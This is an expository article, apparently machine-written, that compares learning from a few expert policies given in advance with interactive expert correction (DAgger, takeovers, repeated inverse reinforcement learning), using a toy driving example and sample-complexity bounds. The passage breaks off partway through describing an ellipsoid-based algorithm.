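# Learning from a few expert policies given in advance, compared with continuous expert correction during training

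## The two kinds of access to an expert, and how their costs are counted

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from the behaviour of an expert, which may be a person or another program. Engineers use it where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a rule that scores it. Driving is a standard case, since a competent driver can demonstrate good driving without being able to state what makes it good. Some methods collect everything they need from the expert before training begins, while others consult the expert throughout training.

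In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) described an agent that performs a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration whenever it acts badly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, pointed out that this requires "continuous interaction with an expert", whereas their own method assumes only "one or a couple expert policies prior to training". Amin's team wanted to keep the number of corrections low, while Huang's team wanted a maxmin policy, which is the policy with the best worst-case result across all reward functions consistent with what the agent knows.

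"Expert policy" and "interaction" can each mean several things, so comparing their costs requires specifying which one is meant. An expert policy may reach the learner as a set of recordings, a short list of numbers, or a program that returns an action for any state. Interaction varies as widely, and some forms require very little from the expert beyond attention.

### A small driving example

In a simple example, a car drives along a straight road and can occupy seven positions across its width, numbered −3 to 3. Position 0 is the centre of the lane, and positions −3 and 3 are on the verge. At every step the driver steers left, which lowers the position by one, steers right, which raises it by one, or holds straight, which leaves it unchanged. Occasionally a gust pushes a centred car one position to the side.

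The car's position is the *state*, and the steering choice is the *action*. A *reward* is a number that scores each step: here 1 while the car is on the road and 0 while it is on the verge. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. One run of the task produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in the run. Let H be 100. (Some authors, Huang's team among them, let the run go on for ever and multiply the reward at each later step by a further discount factor γ below 1, which does a similar job.)

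The expert on this road holds straight at position 0 and steers back towards it from anywhere else. This rule is the *expert policy*, and it earns a total reward of 100 in every run that starts on the road. A learner's *suboptimality* is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. In imitation learning, the learner never sees the rewards, which are used only to evaluate it afterwards. The expert doesn't have to be the best possible driver. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows any policy as the expert, while Huang's team assume an expert whose reward falls short of the optimum by at most a known margin.

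### Behaviour cloning, and why the clone drifts

The simplest way to use an expert is to record it and fit a policy to the recordings. This is *behaviour cloning*, ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. Given n recorded trajectories, the most basic version picks the policy that disagrees with the expert least often. The version that matters more for recent theory uses the logarithmic loss, which Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, write as follows:

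minimise over π:  Σᵢ Σₕ log ( 1 / π(aᵢₕ | sᵢₕ) )

Here sᵢₕ is the state at step h of recorded run i, aᵢₕ is the action the expert took there, and π(a | s) is the probability that the candidate policy gives to action a in state s. The loss for a step is about 0.11 if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives that action a probability of 0.1.

The sum in the cloning loss covers only recorded states. Suppose the expert drives ten runs on the toy road, producing 1,000 state–action pairs. All of them are at positions −1, 0 and 1, because the expert corrects each gust at once. Two policies could copy the expert at those positions but differ at position 2, where the first steers back and the second steers on towards the verge. Their cloning loss would be identical, so the recordings can't be used to distinguish the safe policy from the bad one.

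The lack of examples for position 2 matters because the clone can reach it. Position 1 appears only a few times in the recordings, and a clone that has learned it imperfectly will sometimes steer the wrong way there and end up in position 2. With no example to follow, it is likely to make another error, which carries the car onto the verge, where it has no example either. More recordings would make the first error rarer, but they still wouldn't contain position 2.

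*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) distinguishes two averages. Cloning minimises the learner's average error over the states the *expert* visits, but the learner's performance depends on its average error over the states the *learner* visits. Those states depend on the policy under training, so nobody can list them in advance, and the only way to sample them is to let the learner act.

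How much reward a wrong action loses depends on the road. If the verge is soft and the expert can steer straight back, one wrong action followed by expert driving loses at most 1 unit of reward. If the verge is a ditch that traps the car for the rest of the run, a wrong action at position 2 on the first step loses 99. The *recoverability* μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. Proofs about imitation also rely on *realizability*, the assumption that the learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly. On the toy road, a table with one entry per position satisfies this assumption, but a model that must take the same action everywhere does not.

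### The DAgger loop

Ross and his co-authors proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train the learner on the states it reaches itself. The method needs an expert that can supply an action in those states. The key assumption, according to Kakade and Sun's lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning*, is that the learner can query the expert at any time and in any state.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
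2. In round i, form a mixed driver. At each step it executes the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's own action otherwise.
3. Run the mixed driver and note every state it visits.
4. Obtain the expert's action for each of those states, whichever of the two was driving at the time.
5. Add the new pairs to everything collected so far, and train the next policy on the whole dataset.
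6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

The usual choice is β₁ = 1, so the expert has full control in the first round and the first trained policy is a behaviour clone. After that, β can fall gradually or drop straight to zero. A gradual fall helps because early policies make mistakes that lead to states a better policy will never reach, and expert answers in those states are wasted. If β stays at 1 throughout, the loop reduces to behaviour cloning.

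On the toy road, the first round produces the same recordings as before, at positions −1, 0 and 1. In the second round the clone drives, slips at position 1 and reaches position 2. The expert's answer there is "left", which adds the missing example to the dataset. If the learner still drives onto the verge in a later round, the expert's answer for position 3 is added too.

### What an expert can hand over in advance

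With *offline access*, all expert material is fixed before training and the learner does not consult the expert again. Recorded trajectories are the most common material. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) give public driving datasets as an example and call such data off-policy, because the expert controlled the car and so determined which states appear.

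A summary can take the place of the recordings. Huang's team assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that the agent does not know. The *feature vector* of a policy is then the expected discounted total of each feature when the policy is followed:

Ψ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. Give the toy road two features, "on the road" and "exactly centred", remove the gusts and set γ to 0.9. A driver who holds the centre has the feature vector (10, 10), and a driver who sits at position 1 for ever has (10, 0). The value of a policy is its feature vector multiplied by the weights, so these two numbers are enough to compare the drivers under any weights whatever. They do not reveal which way to steer at position 2. Cloning therefore has no use for a feature vector, while *inverse reinforcement learning*,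 which infers the reward function that an expert's behaviour serves, can work from it. Amin and colleagues accept a similar summary, the expected discounted share of time spent in each state. They prefer it to the full policy because an expert can hardly reveal what it would do in states it cannot reach.

The richest material is a runnable policy, meaning a program that returns the expert's action in any state. Such a policy can be built from recordings. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) took 100 recorded trajectories, about four hours of simulated driving, and cloned an agent that sees the true positions of lanes, lights, vehicles and pedestrians instead of a camera image. They then used this agent as the expert in a DAgger loop for a second agent that has only the camera. The first agent is itself a clone, with no recorded examples away from the expert's path,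 so its answers there could be wrong. To address this, Chen's team shifted and rotated the map during training and moved the target path with it, so that the agent also practised returning to its lane from odd angles. It is less clear how far its answers can be trusted in other unrecorded situations.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that a stand-in trained by imitation cannot outdo the expert it imitates. Their own "coach" learned from rewards by trial and error in the simulator, without demonstrations. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) also trains a teacher from rewards, in a low-compute simulator that draws no images, and then freezes it. A camera-based student drives in a second simulator, which draws images and needs more compute. For each state the student reaches, the frozen teacher starts from the same state in the low-compute simulator and drives a few steps,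 and its path becomes the student's target. This is *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model learns on its own behaviour, using targets from a teacher model.

A runnable policy has features of both kinds of access. The learner queries it during training, so in a proof the access counts as interactive, but no person has to be present and only computation limits the number of queries. That limit can still matter when each query is slow. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, study scheduling problems in which the expert is an optimisation solver, so each expert action requires solving a new hard problem. They mention a case in which the solver ran for 60 minutes on each problem instance. The expert may also need information that exists only in a simulator, or sensors too expensive to fit to the finished product.

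### What an expert can supply during training

*Interactive access* means the learner can obtain expert actions, corrections or demonstrations while it trains. In the original DAgger, the expert supplies an action for every state visited. An *annotation* is one expert action for one state. Li and Zhang distinguish an expert who must annotate a whole trajectory at a time from one who can annotate a single chosen state, a difference that matters a good deal in their proofs. The learner can also initiate requests. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a variant in which a robot requests help only in states that look unfamiliar or from which it estimates a low chance of finishing the task.

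Annotation suits programs better than people. According to another survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), DAgger's expert was usually an algorithm, because it had to relabel every sample. Ross and his co-authors did use a human for one of their tasks, a racing game. Annotation is hard for people partly because it requires so many labels and partly because steering without control is unnatural. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people steer by feeling how the car responds. If the learner is driving, the person's steering has no effect. If control switches at random, as in the mixed driver with β between 0 and 1, the wheel seems to lag, and the person may start to overcorrect, so the labels reflect the strange controls rather than how the person normally drives.

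A *demonstration after a mistake* avoids this. In the protocol of Amin and his co-authors, the agent proposes a policy for each new task and the person judges it. If the policy's value falls short of the best achievable by more than a set tolerance, the person demonstrates the right behaviour for the task. In one of their examples, a car completes a parallel parking manoeuvre and earns the task reward, but it boxes in its neighbours, so the person gives a demonstration. The demonstrations may be few, but the person has to judge a policy for every task, which makes the interaction "continuous" in Huang's sense. Amin and his co-authors reply that the person only has to answer yes or no, and can stop once the agent has identified what the person values.

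The remaining form is the *takeover*, used in HG-DAgger. The learner drives until the person sees it entering an unsafe region. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back and returns control. Only the actions from this stretch, called the *intervention*, enter the dataset. On the toy road, the person would let the car wander to position 1, take over at position 2 and hand back control at 0. The recorded actions come from someone who was actually driving, so their quality should be higher. Kelly's team concede that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

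A takeover is harder to interpret than an annotation. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) counts states as bad from shortly before the person grabs the wheel, because people react late. It also warns that ordinary drivers, unlike trained experts, will not intervene consistently. The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too. Some methods treat every stretch without one as mild approval, while *MILE* (2025) models why the person chose not to step in.

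### Five costs

A comparison of the two kinds of access has to count at least five things: expert actions, time the expert spends watching, runs in the environment, computation, and harm done during training. The amounts of each differ greatly between the two kinds.

| Form of access | Expert actions | Watching | Runs by the learner | Computation | Who drives during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
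| Recordings, used for cloning | H per recorded run | None | None | One round of supervised training | Nobody |
| Feature vector | Enough runs to estimate it | None | None if the environment is known, otherwise many | Repeated planning | Nobody, or the learner |
| Runnable policy in a DAgger loop | None from a person after handover | None | Many | Expert queries and retraining | The learner |
| Annotation by a person | One per state labelled | Every state labelled | Many | Retraining | The learner, or a mixture |
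| Demonstration after a mistake | One demonstration per mistake | Every proposed policy | One per task, if the person judges by watching | Updating the inferred reward | The learner |
| Takeover | Only those during interventions | The whole of every run | Many | Retraining | The learner, until the person steps in |

Expert actions are the easiest to count and the easiest to count misleadingly. Foster and his co-authors count trajectories: one recorded expert run and one fully annotated learner run each add one to the total, although the second is probably the harder job for a person. Li and Zhang count states and put a price on the difference. A recorded state–action pair costs 1 unit and an interactive annotation costs C units, where C is at least 1 and depends on the application. With N_off recorded runs and N_int annotations, the total is

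H · N_off + C · N_int

Ten recorded runs of 100 steps each, plus 200 annotations at C = 3, would come to 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 units. The formula does not count the expert's effort in watching. Li and Zhang note that it may also be inaccurate for takeovers, because driving through a short stretch can take less effort than labelling each of its states separately.

Time spent watching should be counted separately because the dataset does not record it. A person who supervises a 100-step run and takes over for five steps provides five expert actions but has to pay attention for all 100 steps. When the robot requests help itself, people can spend less time watching, though someone must still be available to answer.

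There is a trade-off between runs and computation. Cloning needs no runs by the learner, which is a large part of its appeal when each run wears down a robot or requires heavy image rendering. *OPTED* does its trial and error where runs take few resources, and the student uses the more demanding simulator only to produce the states that the teacher labels. Advance access does not guarantee that a method needs few runs or little computation. Huang's method consults no expert during training, but it repeatedly calls a planning routine that may itself learn by trial and error.

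Harm is the hardest to quantify. A cloned policy can't do any during training, because it doesn't act, but it then encounters position 2 for the first time in service. With DAgger, a half-trained policy encounters it during training, while in control. Whether this is better depends on where the training takes place and who is ready to intervene. In the real-car experiments for HG-DAgger, the obstacles existed only in simulation, and keeping the learner's mistakes harmless took the full attention of two people, a safety driver who monitored the vehicle throughout and a second person who supplied the expert driving from an auxiliary wheel and pedals.

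## What can be proved from one or a few expert policies

A feature vector contains no actions, so a learner that receives only this summary of the expert has to work out how to act. It can do so if it also has a planner, a program that computes the best policy for any reward weights. The main theorems about advance access assume both an expert summary fixed before training and a planner that the learner can call any number of times.

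### Matching the expert's feature vector

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume k known features, each between 0 and 1, and unknown true weights w* whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Their algorithm uses inverse reinforcement learning to guess at w*, but its guarantee holds even if it never recovers the true weights. The value of a policy is w*·Ψ(π), so a learner whose feature vector lies close to the expert's must earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are:

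| w*·Ψ(π) − w*·Ψ(π_E) |  ≤  ‖w*‖ · ‖Ψ(π) − Ψ(π_E)‖  ≤  η

Here π_E is the expert policy, ‖·‖ is straight-line length, and η is the distance between the two feature vectors. The following loop finds a policy that meets this condition.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature vector.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most η, stop.
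4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first policy leaves the car at position 1 on the toy road. The expert's margin over this policy is widest when all the weight falls on "exactly centred". Given this weight, a planner finds a policy that steers towards the centre from every position, including position 2, where a behaviour clone has no guidance. The planner must know how the car moves to do this.

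The loop ends with a list of policies. The designer can examine them and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature vector within η of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows as k/((1−γ)η)², apart from a logarithmic factor.

### How many recordings a feature vector takes

In practice nobody knows the expert's feature vector exactly, and the learner estimates it by averaging over m recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng show that the final policy falls short of the expert by at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

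m ≥ 2k / (η(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m bounded numbers is likely to be from its true mean. If each of the k averages is within η/(2√k) of its true value, the whole estimated vector is within η/2, which leaves an error of up to η/2 for the policy search. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so having more states does not by itself require more recordings.

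The bound still requires about 5,300 recorded runs with five features, γ = 0.9, η = 1 and δ = 0.05, for an error of 1 on a scale where no policy can earn more than 10. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable expert and environment possible, so real tasks can need far fewer runs. For their driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng recorded a single two-minute drive in each of five styles, ran the loop for 30 rounds and obtained policies that visibly reproduced each style. In the "nasty" style, where the driver hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.1167 for the demonstrator and 0.1332 for the learned policy. Abbeel and Ng chose the final policies by inspection, so a person was still needed, but only after training.

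They also compared the method with direct copying on a 128×128 grid whose reward depended on 64 square regions. The feature-matching learner approached the expert's performance after a few recorded runs, far fewer than the copying methods needed. This is expected, because a copier has to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells, while the feature-matcher only has to estimate 64 numbers.

### Using the signs of the features

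Matching an expert has an obvious drawback, which Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out: the learner does almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. They assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad ones, every weight is at least 0, and the weights sum to 1. The learner then looks for

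max over π  min over w  [ w·Ψ(π) − w·Ψ(π_E) ]

This is a game between the learner, who picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent, who picks the weights that make the learner do worst relative to the expert. The learner can always guarantee a margin of at least 0 over the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the learner can guarantee a positive margin without knowing the weights. The algorithm puts more weight on features where the learner trails the expert, replans, and repeats. The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. The bound on the number of recordings also drops a factor of k, but the proof requires three times finer accuracy, so this bound is lower than Abbeel and Ng's only when there are more than nine features. Syed and Schapire believe that their tighter counting argument would also apply to the older algorithm.

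In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one expert drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced these figures exactly. Syed and Schapire's learner drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, and it did the same when given no expert. The signs of the features seem to have supplied all the useful information here.

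### The set of rewards that fit the expert

Huang and colleagues do not ask the learner to match or beat the expert. They use the expert only to rule out reward weights, on the assumption that the expert's policy is within a known tolerance ε of the best possible. The weights that survive form the set

P_R = { w : w·Ψ(π_E) ≥ w·Ψ(π) − ε for every policy π }

where each weight lies between −1 and 1. The maxmin policy is the one that solves

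max over π  min over w in P_R  w·Ψ(π)

The approach extends easily to several experts. Each expert i has its own environment and tolerance εᵢ and contributes a set of inequalities. A weight vector must satisfy every expert's inequalities. The experts can behave quite differently as long as one weight vector accounts for all of their behavior. The learner's environment may also differ from all of theirs, provided the features are the same.

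P_R has an inequality for every possible policy, which is far too many to write down, so Huang and colleagues use a *separation oracle*, a procedure that tests one candidate at a time.

1. Take a candidate weight vector w′.
2. Plan the best policy for w′ in the expert's environment.
3. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε under w′, reject w′. The policy just found supplies an inequality that w′ breaks and every member of P_R satisfies.
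4. Otherwise, accept w′.

One planning call is enough because if the best policy does not beat the expert by more than ε, no other policy does. With several experts, the oracle runs the test once in each expert's environment.

### An exact solution and a faster approximate one

The exact solution uses the ellipsoid method, a general technique for optimising over a region accessible only through an oracle. The method encloses the answer in an ellipsoid and tests its centre. If the oracle rejects the centre, the inequality that the centre violates rules out part of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller one. Huang and colleagues use it to maximise z subject to the constraints that z ≤ w·μ for every w in P_R and that μ is the feature vector of some policy.

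Testing a candidate pair (μ, z) takes two steps. The first uses the planner to check whether any policy could produce μ, which itself requires a run of the ellipsoid method. The second runs the ellipsoid method again to find the weights in P_R that are worst for μ. By the time the search has found the best μ, the planner has produced a list of policies whose feature vectors average to μ when combined in the right proportions. Choosing among these policies at random in those proportions gives the maxmin policy. By the theorem, the whole procedure takes polynomial time if the planner does. However, it runs one ellipsoid search inside another, and Huang and colleagues concede that it may need a lot of computation.

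Their practical algorithm treats the problem as a repeated game and uses a method called follow the perturbed leader. In each of T rounds:

1. The learner adds up all the weights that the opponent has chosen so far, adds a random number for each feature, and plans the best policy for the total.
2. The opponent adds up the feature vectors of all the learner's earlier policies, adds random numbers of its own, and picks the weights in P_R that give this total the lowest score.

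The final policy draws one of the T policies at random for each run. The random numbers stop each player from lurching between extreme choices that the other could exploit. Over the whole game, the learner does almost as well as if it had played the best single policy from the start, and the opponent almost as well as with the best single choice of weights. Adding the two shortfalls and dividing by T gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the policy's worst case is below the true maxmin value by at most

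k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

For k = 5 and ξ = 0.05, the numerator is about 323. An error of 1 therefore takes about 104,000 rounds, and an error of one half takes four times as many. These rounds take computation but none of the expert's time. Counting rounds underestimates the computation, because finding the opponent's weights takes many oracle tests and each test calls the planner again.

The proof's constants also assume that a policy's discounted feature totals add up to at most k. On a grid with one terrain per cell and γ = 0.95, they can add up to 20. With k = 5, rescaling the features to fit the assumption makes the error four times larger, which raises the number of rounds needed to guarantee an error of 1 to about 1.7 million. The algorithm seems to need far fewer rounds in practice. On a 50×50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took a little under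 an hour on a desktop computer. The formula would require about 65 million rounds to guarantee an error of 1 for the same problem.

### Two routes

A small example in the paper by Huang and colleagues shows why apprenticeship learning can return a different policy from the maxmin method. The example has two routes and two possible sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, and the expert takes the top route.

| Route | Reward under w₁ | Reward under w₂ | Worst case |
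|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Suppose the tolerance is 25. The expert's route is the best one under w₁ and 20 short of the best under w₂, so both sets of weights remain possible. Apprenticeship learning compares each route with the expert's and takes the top one, because the bottom one might lose 10 relative to the expert. The maxmin learner compares the routes' worst cases, which are 70 for the top route and 90 for the bottom, and takes the bottom one.

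If the opponent may use any mixture of w₁ and w₂, the top route's worst case is 90 − ε for tolerances ε up to 20, while the bottom route's is always 90. A tolerance of 1 therefore sends the learner along the bottom route, just as a tolerance of 20 does. If w₁ is the truth, the expert was exactly right, and the learner loses 10 units by guarding against the worst case.

### The grid and the cart

For their first experiment, Huang and colleagues built an expert policy on a 10×10 grid with four kinds of terrain, each with a reward between −0.5 and 0 per step, and a goal worth 10. The learner had to cross a 50×50 grid where a fifth terrain covered about a fifth of the cells. Over 100 runs, the maxmin policy never entered the fifth terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert. A comparison policy, computed from the true rewards of the four familiar terrains and a random guess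 for the fifth, did enter it. When one move in ten went in a random direction, the maxmin policy kept further away from the unknown terrain but still sometimes slipped into it.

The experiment measures how often each policy touched the new terrain, which differs from measuring reward because the new terrain had no true reward to lose. The algorithm ran for 5,000 rounds and averaged the last 2,500 policies. With that many rounds and the features rescaled as above, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 18 for five features, which exceeds the value of the goal. The clean result is therefore explained more by how the algorithm behaves in practice than by the proof. It is also unclear how much expert data "one expert policy" represents. The number of recordings followed a published formula, but the paper does not report the number itself, and a reviewer complained about this.

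The second experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step before it fails. Huang and colleagues marked a blue zone to the left of the centre and a yellow zone to the right. Expert A had trained with only the blue zone present and a penalty of 2 for each step in it. Expert B had trained with only the yellow zone present and a reward of 2 for each step in it. A learner given only expert A stayed in a narrow band between the zones. A learner given both experts went further right and entered the yellow zone.

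### Why the learner avoids what no expert has met

The behaviour in both experiments follows from the definition of P_R. In the 10×10 grid no policy can reach the fifth terrain, so its feature total is 0 for the expert and every alternative, and its weight drops out of every inequality. The opponent can therefore set that weight to −1, twice the penalty of the worst terrain the expert could have encountered, and always does. The same would happen if the fifth terrain were a better road surface.

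With this caution, avoiding a single unknown cell justifies a detour of roughly ten cells if the mildest familiar terrain carries a penalty of 0.1 per step. In CartPole, the learner with expert A alone avoided a zone that would have given it a reward of 2 per step. An agent that could ask, as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, might discover this reward from one correction, but with offline access the mistake is permanent unless someone supplied expert B in advance.

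It would therefore help to know which additional experts are worth having. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study the same kind of constraint for several imperfect experts in one environment. They prove that a new expert is certain to shrink the set of possible rewards if

ε′ < α / |Z|

where ε′ is the new expert's tolerance, α is the share of its (discounted) time spent on state–action pairs that no earlier expert visited, and |Z| is the number of pairs already visited. Rewards are on a scale where they sum to 1 over all pairs. An expert that spends a fifth of its time on new pairs, when the others have covered 50, has to be within 0.004 of optimal. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, but it rewards variety: a mediocre expert who goes somewhere new can be more useful than another good one who doesn't.

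Their experiments are consistent with this. On a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each expert knew only one shortcut. The error of the inferred reward, measured by how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under that reward, dropped from 0.389 with one expert to 0.043 with twenty. The error of a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled recordings only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550. Another test used a small language model and five arithmetic tools, and each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned scoring model scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five.

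Demonstrations in environments that work differently can further narrow down the possible rewards. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), recent proofs show that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity left by one. The proofs assume an expert who favours better actions but keeps some randomness, since this behaviour is more informative than always taking the best action. Someone still has to choose the two environments well, and the proofs don't help with a feature that appears in neither.

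### The all-zero reward

A more basic problem is that the definition of P_R always allows the all-zero reward. If every weight is 0, every policy earns 0 and no expert falls short, so this reward satisfies every expert's inequalities, regardless of how many experts there are or how good they are. No policy can then have a worst case above 0. The two-route example works only because it limits the opponent to w₁, w₂ and their mixtures. Including the zero reward would remove the difference between 70 and 90.

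A positive tolerance makes this worse because it admits perverse rewards. On the gust-free toy road, with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, the expert holds the centre and has the feature vector (10, 10). A driver who starts in the centre and heads straight for the verge spends three steps on the road and has the vector (2.71, 1). If the weights are −1 for being on the road and 0.7 for being centred, the expert earns −3 and the verge driver earns −2.01. The expert is 0.99 short of the best, which is within the tolerance, so these weights belong to P_R. No weights in P_R give the verge driver a total below about −2.01. The maxmin criterion therefore ranks driving off the road above the expert's policy.

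The simplest of several repairs is to keep the weights away from zero, which Syed and Schapire do by requiring them to sum to 1. This is enough on the toy road, where the centred driver then earns 10 under every permitted reward and no policy has a better worst case. Huang and colleagues' framework could include such a rule, since it lets the designer add known inequalities to P_R. Their experiments probably avoid the problem because part of the reward is fixed in advance, with 10 for reaching the goal and 1 for each step the pole stays up.

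Normalising does not remove every useless reward. Kim and colleagues also fix the sum of the rewards, but they note that this still allows a constant reward, which gives every policy the same score. They therefore pick the reward under which the experts most outperform a policy known to be poor. This gives the learner a definite objective, but it relies on one reward and no longer protects against the worst one.

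Another repair is to measure the worst case by a policy's loss relative to the best policy for the same reward, a method Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Under the all-zero reward no policy loses anything, so that reward can't be the worst case. In the expert's own environment, the expert's policy by definition loses at most ε under every reward in P_R, and the perverse result on the toy road no longer occurs. Lazzati and Metelli object that the method can be too conservative, is hard to compute, and gives an answer that depends on how one bounds the set of rewards, with no obvious right way to do so. They prefer to average over the possible rewards, which yields a policy that repeats the expert's actions as far as the new environment allows. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability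 in Reward Learning* (2025), they keep the worst-case approach and prove limits on the data and computation it needs for comparing two policies.

### What the guarantees take for granted

The learner on the 50×50 grid avoided the fifth terrain because it had a feature for that terrain and could detect it without knowing its reward. A hazard with no feature of its own would not have affected the plan. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tests this harder case with a robot whose designer has written a reward for a world without lava. The robot has a feature for lava in two versions of the test and only raw observations in two others. By treating the designer's reward as uncertain evidence and planning cautiously, it avoided lava even without the feature. Unlike Huang and colleagues' method, this one assumes a probability distribution over rewards.

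The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. Speed may be good on an open road and bad near a school, and no single weight on speed can express this, so the designer would need to add a feature for "fast near a school". Abbeel and Ng show that small departures from linearity reduce their learner's performance only proportionately. The maxmin method depends just as much on the tolerance ε. If the expert is worse than ε allows, the true weights may fall outside P_R, and the guarantee then doesn't cover the true reward. A large enough ε avoids this but lets in more rewards, which makes the learned policy more cautious.

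The maxmin method also needs a planner for the learner's environment and one for each expert's, and the main theorems assume that these planners find the exact optimum. Huang and colleagues also prove a version for approximate planners, with a small additional loss, but the planners have to become more precise as the number of rounds grows. In CartPole they used Q-learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error and came with no such guarantee of precision. Syed and Schapire sketch the case where the learner has to infer from the expert's recordings how the environment works. The number of recordings in their bound then grows with the cube of the number of states, so the expert may again have to supply many recordings.

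The theorems limit how badly the finished policy can do, but not how much damage a trial-and-error planner does while practising. Limiting that damage requires something else, such as a simulator or a stored fallback policy that can take control. One reviewer remarked that the word "safe" in the title of the paper by Huang and colleagues suggests safety during training, while the method provides robustness to a wrong reward.

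## What can be proved when the expert corrects each mistake

A learner that can go back to the expert doesn't have to guard for ever against rewards it cannot rule out, because each correction rules out more of them. For repeated inverse reinforcement learning, Amin and colleagues prove limits on how many corrections this takes. They split the person's reward in each task into two parts:

Y = θ* + R

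Here R is the reward for the task itself, such as points for parking the car. The other part, θ*, is what the person cares about in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. It gives each state a fixed value between −1 and 1, which the agent does not know. The agent knows R, the starting position and the effects of actions, all of which may differ from one task to the next.

The loss of a proposed policy is how far its discounted average reward per step falls below that of the best policy for the task. A loss above the tolerance ε counts as a mistake, and the expert responds with a demonstration.

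### Why one task is not enough

Infinitely many candidates for θ* are consistent with what the person does in a single task. On the toy road without gusts, an expert who stays in the centre might value the centre at 1 and every other position at 0, but staying there would also be optimal if the centre were worth only 0.1. A new task can distinguish the two cases. If R gives a reward of 0.5 for being at position 1, an expert who values the centre at 1 stays there, while one who values it at 0.1 moves to position 1.

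No task can reveal a difference that adds the same constant to every state. The shares of time a policy spends in each state sum to 1, so the value of every policy rises by that constant and their ranking stays the same. Amin and colleagues prove that every other difference can be detected in some task. If two candidates θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, setting R to −θ′ makes every state worth 0 under θ′, so every policy is optimal. Under θ, at least two states still have different values, so in a task where the agent can either stay in the lower-valued state or move to the higher-valued one, staying is a mistake.

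Fixing θ* at 0 in one reference state removes the leftover constant. The known task reward R also makes it possible to rule out an all-zero θ*, which no fixed set of experts could do under the maxmin method. If θ* were zero everywhere, the person would maximise R, so a single demonstration that does not maximise R is enough to rule it out.

### When the agent chooses the tasks

If the agent can choose any task, it can find θ* by binary search. It uses an environment where the person in each state can either stay there forever or move to the reference state, where the reward is always 0. The person stays in state s if θ*(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so the agent learns from each demonstration whether θ*(s) is above or below −R(s).

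Suppose θ*(s) is 0.3. With R(s) = 0 the person stays, so θ*(s) is at least 0. With R(s) = −0.5 the person leaves, so θ*(s) is at most 0.5. Two more tasks, with R(s) = −0.25 and −0.375, narrow the range to between 0.25 and 0.375. After n demonstrations the midpoint of the range is within 2⁻ⁿ of the truth, so four are enough for an accuracy of 0.1. The number of demonstrations needed for an accuracy of ε grows as log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states.

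This last property depends heavily on how much one demonstration contains. The task starts in a random state, and each demonstration shows what the person would do from every possible starting state. With ten states, four demonstrations contain forty answers. An agent working for a real driver also rarely has this much control over the tasks, because the driver's errands determine them.

### When the tasks come from outside

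Amin and colleagues therefore also let an adversary choose the tasks. They represent each policy by a vector x, whose entries are the shares of discounted time the policy spends in each of d states (leaving out the reference state), so the policy's value is (θ* + R)·x. As in the exact maxmin solution, the search uses a shrinking ellipsoid (a stretched ball). Here it has d dimensions and contains every θ* not yet ruled out.

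1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid around all the candidates, and use its centre c as the current guess.
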